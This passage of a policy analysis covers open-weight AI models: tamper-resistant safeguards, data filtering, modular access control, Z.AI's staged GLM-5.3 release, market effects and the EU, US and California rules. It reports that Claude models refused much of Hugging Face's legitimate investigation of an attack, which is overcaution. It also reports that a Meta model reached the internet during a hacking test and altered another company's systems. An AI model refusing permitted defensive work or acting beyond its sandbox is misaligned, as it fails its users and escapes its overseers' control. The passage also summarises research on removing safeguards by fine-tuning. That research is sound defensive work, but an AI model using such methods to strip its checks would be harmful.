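Filtering has to happen before or during training, so it can't help once a model is finished. Developers can apply tamper-resistant training to a finished model to try to make its safeguards survive later modification. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known version, TAR.

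They began with a model that already had an ordinary safeguard. In each round they simulated attacks on it by fine-tuning and measured how far the dangerous ability came back. They then adjusted the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less, while keeping the model good at harmless tasks. Put simply, the training tries to minimise this sum:

*a* × (average success of the simulated attacks) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

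The developer chooses *a* and *b* to set how much each part counts. If *a* is too high, the model becomes safe but useless, since even replacing its weights with random noise would stop every attack.

The strength of the protection also depends on how the developer defines an attack's "success". When the team rewarded the model for predicting dangerous text badly, the protection affected only the early steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for being as uncertain as possible about that text worked much better. The team then tried up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguards lasted for hundreds of fine-tuning steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a handful.

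O'Brien and colleagues cite two later, less favorable evaluations, by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, which found that TAR did not hold up well against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

Casper and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. People who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when others attack it, even the best defences last only several hundred steps. Each step normally uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. It can arise without any dishonesty, because small changes in an attack's settings can change the result, and a safeguard that stops one attack may fail against another. Tse and colleagues add that "unlearning"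 methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model, have tended to hide the knowledge instead.

The same caution should apply to *Deep Ignorance*. Its 10,000-step result comes from the team that built the filter, and the team acknowledges that a different attack could have recovered more.

### Keeping risky abilities in a removable part

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who wants one version of a model that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another that can't. With filtering, the developer has to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

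*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The team is from the company AE Studio and Anthropic, with one independent researcher. GRAM adds modules to the model and updates them selectively during training so that each specialises in a sensitive subject. The developer can then switch each module on or off. For an open-weight release, the developer could publish the model without the virology module and offer the complete version only to approved users.

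Researchers tested GRAM on made-up stories and on realistic material about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Switching off a module disabled the targeted ability and preserved the rest. The disabled ability was also harder to restore through fine-tuning than one removed by unlearning. GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion weights came close to matching models trained on filtered data.

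They also found that as model size increased, filtering reduced the models' performance more and more on the removed subjects but only a little on everything else. If that trend continued, filtering would work better in large models than in small ones. But GLM-5.3 is about 150 times the size of the largest model they tested, and AE Studio describes the research as preliminary in its summary, also titled *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

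Modules probably share filtering's other weaknesses. A user could still supply the missing information, and removing a cybersecurity module might leave the general programming ability that hacking depends on. The developer also has to choose the sensitive subjects before training starts and keep the withheld modules from leaking.

### How Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3

A staged release doesn't change the model by itself. It gives the developer time to find problems, and gives defenders a head start. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 went as follows:

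- **14 August 2026.** Z.AI announced the model, published its hacking scores and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. On the same day, as Axios reported, Z.AI opened a site listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, and offered to scan open-source projects for others.
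- **Before the weights came out.** Z.AI opened the model to a wider public through subscriptions and a programming interface.
- **By 27 August.** Z.AI published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3-Flash, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported. Users had already been trying it under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it.
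- **28 August.** The full weights appeared on Hugging Face, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to outside customers, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it isn't neutral, but the delay still looks like a real change in practice.

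Two weeks is long enough for partners to report serious problems with the model, but still too short for most organisations to install fixes for the flaws it can find. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but Z.AI itself acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the model once the weights were public. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

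### What a regulator could check

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems and group them by stage of a model's life. The table paraphrases the problems, except in the last row, which gives only the general aim.

| Stage | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; when dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
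| Training methods | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model using harmful information that somebody supplies |
| Tampering tests | How to standardise them; which modifications to include; how to find the strongest attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to secure a model split between the user's machine and the developer's; how to make a split model fast enough; whether locked hardware or encryption could work |
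| Tracing | How to identify a published model and the changes people have made to it |

Staged release is the easiest method to verify. A regulator can check the dates, the agreements with testers and the list of people who had access. These records would show that a delay took place. To judge whether the delay achieved anything, the regulator would also need the testers' findings and some evidence that a bad result would have stopped the release.

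Filtering is harder to verify from documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An inspector would need access to the filter and at least a sample of the data. Cryptographic "proof of training" might eventually let a developer prove that it followed a particular process without revealing the data, but this is still being researched.

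A regulator can learn more by testing the finished model. An evaluator with the full weights can try to restore the dangerous ability and measure how much comes back, whichever method the developer used. With a modular model, the evaluator could also compare the complete version with the one meant for publication. Anthropic, which sells closed models, likewise argued in July 2026 that testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk.

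When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. No standard test exists yet, so a developer could choose attacks that its safeguards happen to survive. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the attacks, especially when the developer claims that its model resists tampering. If the evaluator restores a dangerous ability cheaply, that is strong evidence against publishing the weights. A failure to restore it is weaker evidence in favor of publishing, because attackers can keep trying for years after the release.

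## What would restrictions on open weights cost?

Blocking a model's release prevents its useful applications along with its misuse. A ban on all open-weight models would raise the price of routine AI work and end a good deal of research that nobody can do through a company's interface. A rule that held back only the most dangerous models would do much less damage. Its main drawback would be weaker competition among the best models, where prices have fallen least.

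### Competition and price

The owner of a closed model decides who may sell it and at what price. Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can usually offer it, so sellers compete and the price moves towards the cost of running the model, which is never zero. As Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out, every answer uses computing power, so a provider's costs grow with its sales.

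There is good evidence that open-weight models are cheaper. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, and found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that open models' share of one marketplace also changes with their relative price and ability, which is consistent with their taking business from closed models. The best-known case is DeepSeek R1, which cost $0.55 per million input tokens when it came out in January 2025, against $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview (Taboga, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026).

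The strongest reply is that most customers haven't switched to open models. Closed models still process nearly 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to MIT Sloan's summary of research by Nagle and Yue, who estimate that moving demand to the best-value models would save about $25 billion a year. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that even drastic price differences had only a weak effect on demand. Most of the $25 billion is therefore a saving that customers could make but don't. Some may know something about reliability that benchmarks don't measure.

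The discount also shrinks near the frontier. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens of input, compared with $5 to $10 for the closest American models, but it used more tokens to reach an answer. Taboga compared the cost of running one full set of tests:

| Model | Weights | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 |
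| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |

So K3 was 29 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, far short of 90 per cent. Its licence may help to keep the price up, because competition between hosts works best when any company can become one. Companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged exactly what Moonshot did, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

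### Control over data and tools

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep confidential records on site, adapt the model to its work and decide for itself when to upgrade. It can also get answers faster. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a rescue drone, which can't wait for a distant server to reply.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the best evidence that control over a model matters. After the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June, the British government began to study how losing American frontier models would affect its economy and security, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. In July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because Claude Opus and Fable had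 refused a large part of the work. Brookings reports that their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Countries without leading developers of their own probably have even more to gain from control over the models they use.

Most users get only part of this benefit, however. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a small firm will normally rent the model from a hosting company, which then handles the firm's data. The firm can still change hosts and keep the same model, which customers of a closed developer can't count on.

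Critics also argue that using a foreign developer's weights creates a different kind of dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warned that companies can rename a Chinese model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so people using those products may not know whose training choices they rely on. The committees added that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Existing copies would keep working, but they would soon be out of date because new models arrive every few months.

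### Outside research and scrutiny

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine the calculations inside it, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, while one who uses it through an interface sees only what the developer lets the model return.

The later tests that exposed TAR's weaknesses, for example, required this freedom to retrain a model. Fine-tuning services for closed models allow some such experiments, but the developer sets the limits and can end the service.

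Supporters often compare open-weight models to open-source software, a comparison that is only partly right. Outsiders can read the code of open-source software and report mistakes, but nobody can find a flaw by reading trillions of weights.

Developers can also let outsiders test a model without publishing its weights. The British and American government institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July, four days before its weights were released. Governments can arrange such access much more easily than universities can, so a ban would hurt independent researchers most.

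### Dependence on a few firms

If three companies supply most of the world's advanced AI, a fault, a price rise or a political decision at one of them affects millions of people at once. Open weights let more companies supply a good model.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent, while DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, went from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months. Closed rivals also grew over the same period, so open weights can't explain the whole decline in concentration. The four largest firms still had 81 per cent of the market.

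The best reply comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Kahn reports his argument that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this because they need the computing too. Moonshot's experience supports him. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it didn't have enough capacity to meet demand. Taboga also expects open weights to move profits to companies with infrastructure, customers and distribution, several of which are already among the largest in the world.

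### The dispute of July 2026

All four arguments came up in a dispute that started with Kimi K3. Moonshot opened the model to customers on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that support for restricting Chinese models was growing again inside the US government. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

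- adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that makes exports to the named companies subject to a licence
- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- allowing American companies to host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using supply-chain powers against the models

Other officials had blocked all four ideas because they worried about stifling innovation, but some of those officials had since left. Two days after the report, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The administration still said it supported open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

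The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Palantir. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined that weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

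Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Amodei published a statement on Anthropic's website. The two documents compare as follows.

| Issue | Industry letter | Amodei's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Against | Against |
| Distillation | Targeted measures against unlawful extraction, no sweeping limits on the technique | A crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
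| Testing | More evaluation, with protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |
| Chips | No request about exports | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling |
| Public support | Computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools | No request |

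Amodei also agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The most important disagreement is about when to act. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for closed models but a poor rule for very capable open-weight ones, because nobody can recall them once the harm appears. Amodei handles this problem better, but he doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails his test. If failure blocks publication, then mandatory testing is a selective ban on open weights, and how much is lost depends on where the pass mark is set.

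The measures that officials had discussed mostly aimed to stop American companies from using Chinese models, but as Amodei pointed out, the people who would misuse these models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. American customers would have lost most of the benefits described above, while criminals could still have downloaded the weights.

The administration soon backed away. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's new voluntary framework for advanced AI expressly placed no restrictions on open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government hadn't put any open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

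### Commercial interests on both sides

Nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that its large customers OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Cloud companies can rent out computing power for a model they didn't pay to train. Replit, a software company that builds on other developers' models, signed the letter too, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

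Sellers of closed models, on the other hand, would gain from restrictions. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. That is consistent with Amodei's statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights, since limits on chips and distillation also restrict Chinese rivals. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it later signed the letter. Forlini suggests that it may have worried that the government would decide which models companies can offer.

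Many companies have interests on both sides. Microsoft, which organised the letter, has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon, which signed it, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Share prices don't fit the simple account either. Nvidia fell 17 per cent after DeepSeek R1, because investors thought cheaper AI might need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models fell most in Taboga's comparison. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, fell 35 per cent and MiniMax fell 17 per cent, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell only 2 and 5 per cent. Taboga warns that other news moved markets on the same days, and trading in those futures may be thin. Still, investors seem to have thought a strong open model threatened its open rivals more than the closed leaders.

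### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only companies like itself can easily meet. Such rules can favor large companies because testing and paperwork cost about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large company spends less per customer. Sacks also predicts long queues for model approval, and small companies are less able to afford delays.

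Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic has supported often exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. These points address the concern well for startups and university laboratories, but they do little for Moonshot or an American company trying to build an open-weight rival to Claude, because any sensible rule about frontier risk would cover those companies.

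Open-weight developers could lose out even under a rule worded identically for everyone. Suppose the rule requires a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably. Closed developers could rely partly on server-side safeguards, which open-weight developers don't have, so the rule would leave the top of the market to closed models. That loss would result from a real difference in risk, and would exist even if Anthropic had never lobbied anyone.

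Motives are therefore weak evidence of capture. It is better to ask whether a proposed rule goes further than the danger requires, for instance by covering weak models or letting established companies choose the tests. The government restrictions discussed in July 2026 do badly by this standard because they singled out models by nationality. Mandatory testing of all highly capable models does better, provided that an independent body runs it.

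### Do free models discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, made the opposite complaint in a post on 17 July (reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026). He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on AI infrastructure. He thought a world dominated by these models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Ball didn't propose a ban, and said he might accept open weights at K3's level of risk.

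Ball's argument about investment deserves more attention than the remark about communism. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at Ai2, explains it in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Strong open models force closed developers to charge less, which leaves them less profit to reinvest. Investors also expect these companies to be worth less, so raising money gets harder. Lambert thinks Ball is right about this but welcomes the effect, because slower progress at the frontier would give society more time to adapt.

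In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball for the International Center for Law and Economics, Stout (2026) cited the example of Linux. Linux is free and copies many functions of Windows, yet it became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from other products and services built around it. Stout also argued that if frontier models are valuable, customers will pay for them despite the free alternatives, and if customers won't pay, the models aren't worth the price.

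This last step doesn't necessarily follow, because a very valuable invention can still be a bad investment if rivals copy it before the inventor has recovered the cost. This is the usual reason for having patents. A company that is alone at the frontier for a year can earn far more from a model than one that is alone for two months.

Linux is also an imperfect precedent, because programmers can contribute their own labour, while somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model. Artzi raises this problem in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* and adds that, if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking" on closed companies' spending. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. Developers must be counting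 on later returns, and Moonshot's demand for agreements with large hosts looks like an attempt to collect some.

So far the evidence is against the strong version of Ball's claim. Use of open-weight models rose sharply in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1, but Taboga found that use of closed models also kept growing and that demand for AI chips did not decline. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, according to figures Kahn cites, even though K3 came out in between. Investment might have grown even faster without open models, but nobody has measured that. Still, a regulator who wanted to protect research spending would have a better case for acting against covert distillation, which takes directly from the company that did the research, than for restricting open weights.

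### Which benefits need weights at the frontier?

A rule that restricted only the most dangerous models would preserve most of the savings. *State of AI* found that customers mainly use open models for high-volume, lower-value work and closed ones for harder tasks. The industry letter itself recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller models for the rest. A shop that sorts customer emails with an older open model, for example, would not be affected.

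Du found that prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models about every 1.55 years, but flagship prices followed no clear trend. These rates are rough, since prices varied widely even within each group. If competition is weakest among the best models, the rule would remove a supplier from the part of the market where an additional one is worth most.

Users would also keep most of the control that open weights give them. A hospital can keep its records private by running a year-old model on its own machines. Organisations that need the most capable models on their own machines would lose out, such as a security team investigating an attack that closed models refuse to discuss. Many research questions can be studied without the newest model, but researchers studying dangers that appear only in the most capable models would need some form of structured access.

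Restrictions would most weaken the protection that open weights give against dependence on a few firms. If a supplier cut off service, a country or company could still use older open models for routine tasks, but those models would not replace frontier ones. Lambert wants open models to stay slightly behind closed ones, as a buffer against new risks, but warns that if the gap grows too large, the freedom to customise them may be worth very little.

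The losses from a restriction also depend on how well a test can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. In biology, a rule might hold back a few models, or only some of their knowledge, with little effect on ordinary business. In hacking, the dangerous skills overlap so much with ordinary programming that the same rule would take away models many companies want. A fixed limit on hacking ability that covers one or two models today would cover many more in a few years, including models that had become cheap and ordinary by then.

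## What do existing frameworks require of open-weight models?

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI rulebooks bans open-weight models as a class or requires every model to pass a test before its developer publishes the weights. The European Union has the most detailed rules. It exempts developers of smaller open-source models from some paperwork, but developers of the most powerful models have the same safety duties whether their models are open or closed. California also applies the same rules to open and closed models. The US federal review reportedly does not cover open-weight models, and China mostly regulates the services that companies offer using a model.

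### The European Union's exemption and its limits

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts posting the weights for download as offering the model, so the Act also covers a developer in Beijing that gives its model away.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission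 bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The basic duties and the open-source exemption come from *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text, and Article 54, which covers foreign developers.

| Duty | Open-source model that qualifies for the exemption | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
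| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | No | Yes |

The exemption covers only paperwork, which is less than its critics and supporters tend to assume. It rests on the theory that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. Developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary because weights reveal little about the data used to train them. The safety duties in the last row don't apply to any model below the systemic-risk level, open or closed, so openness gives developers no advantage there.

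"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause, for instance to public health or security. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed capable enough to pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will do so, but may argue that the model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk. Under *Recital 104*, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations.

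Olmo 3 shows where the two thresholds fall. Its largest version has 32 billion weights, and Ai2's training dataset has 5.9 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

That is eleven times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a ninth of that for systemic risk, so Olmo 3 can use the exemption if its licence qualifies.

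The Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability. GLM-5.3, for example, got better at hacking in later training, which may barely change the total computing power that a threshold measures. Designation is supposed to cover these cases, but for an open-weight model it has to happen before publication.

Some of the duties in *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, are also hard to apply to open-weight models. Developers can easily test a model before release, but they can't easily report incidents on other people's machines, and protecting weights against theft is pointless once they are public. A voluntary code of practice helps developers to comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers of open-weight models to put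 safeguards in place before publication, document their models clearly and warn downstream users.

### Which licences qualify?

A developer gets the exemption only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- permission for research or non-commercial use only
- a ban on redistribution
- an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
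- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The test also covers the developer's business model. A developer fails if it charges companies but not academics, or if the model is available only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Developers may still sell optional support or a premium version.

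A developer can impose some safety conditions and still qualify for the exemption. It may verify users' identities, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

By these tests, several well-known "open" models probably don't qualify. Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, which closely resembles the Commission's last example. GLM-5.3 is a closer case, because Z.AI could defend its security review for very large companies as a safety condition. But the condition depends on the customer's wealth rather than the danger of the use, so the Commission might well reject it. If either model doesn't qualify, its developer would have to complete the full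 paperwork even if the model fell below the systemic-risk threshold.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Most people who fine-tune a model take on no duties as a provider. The Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, which usually means the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

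This test makes sense for a health ministry that adapts a model to local medical notes, but it is a poor test for the removal of safeguards, which takes very little computing. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien's team trained its models on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them with further training on at most 305 million. For a model of fixed size, the computing used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the longest attack used about 0.06 per cent of the original amount. It would have needed to be about 600 times longer to reach one third.

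The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. It holds whoever makes a large modification responsible because the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how it would affect systemic risk. Cheap fine-tuning is easy to foresee, so by the same reasoning the original developer should arguably test for it before release. The guidelines would be clearer if they required this explicitly.

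### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but barely changed the articles on general-purpose models. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no amendments between Article 50 and Article 56, so the threshold, the exemption and the systemic-risk duties remain the same. Two other changes affect open models.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* says the Act's open-source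 exemptions "are not blank cheques", and the general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited ones.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk from open models was clearest for this harm, so the ban is well aimed. Its effect on published weights is less certain. The ban applies to AI systems, and a bare file of weights may not be a system until somebody adds an interface. A court would also have to decide whether switching off a filter in a few minutes counts as significant technical modification. If it does, a developer could comply by including a safeguard that almost anyone could easily remove.

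The second change is in Article 25, which covers the supply of components for high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants. A supplier must agree in writing with the maker of the system on what information and technical access it will provide. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Developers who publish weights usually have no contact with the people who download them, so these agreements could be awkward to arrange. The main high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, which gives the Commission time to explain how the agreements should work.

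EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office can also require a developer to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Withdrawal would not remove existing copies of an open-weight model.

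Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American federal review

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed leading companies the framework for these examinations. It covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, according to American press reports summarised in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Submission is voluntary, though some industry representatives thought it would be risky to release a model without submitting it first.

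*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) both report that the White House framework for reviewing AI models exempts open-weight models. The details are uncertain because the White House kept the framework secret, and it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Xinhua reports that the government could later review an exempt open-weight model if its abilities jumped. The secrecy is therefore a problem for small developers in particular. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, so they may not know what would trigger a review of their models.

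Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exclusion. Anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a safety review fairly ineffective. The administration also wants American companies to publish more models to compete with cheap Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said the administration is "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open ...".

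In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks the industry's campaign against a ban on open weights went too far. He also opposes a ban, but sees no reason to exempt open-weight models from testing. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a hacking test, it reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported rule, a company could avoid review of a capable model by publishing its weights, which it can't undo.

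MacCarthy's reply to the point about removable safeguards is weaker. He says people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. They can, but the company can close the customer's account, and a distilled copy is often worse than the original. A better reply is that this review measures hacking ability, which remains when somebody removes the safeguards.

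The competition argument deserves some weight, but a delay of at most 30 days is modest, and Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks though no American rule required it. The government could also use the time to warn defenders, even if it had no power to stop a release. MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail testing. He also argues that exempting open models gives up leverage in talks with China, because Washington could have made testing a condition of access to the American market.

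On balance, the exclusion looks like a mistake for the few open-weight models with near-frontier hacking ability. It makes sense for the rest, but a threshold based on ability would have excluded them anyway.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

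The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights must file the same report as one that offers access through an interface. However, the law sensibly requires developers to describe protections against theft only for unreleased weights, since anyone can download published ones.

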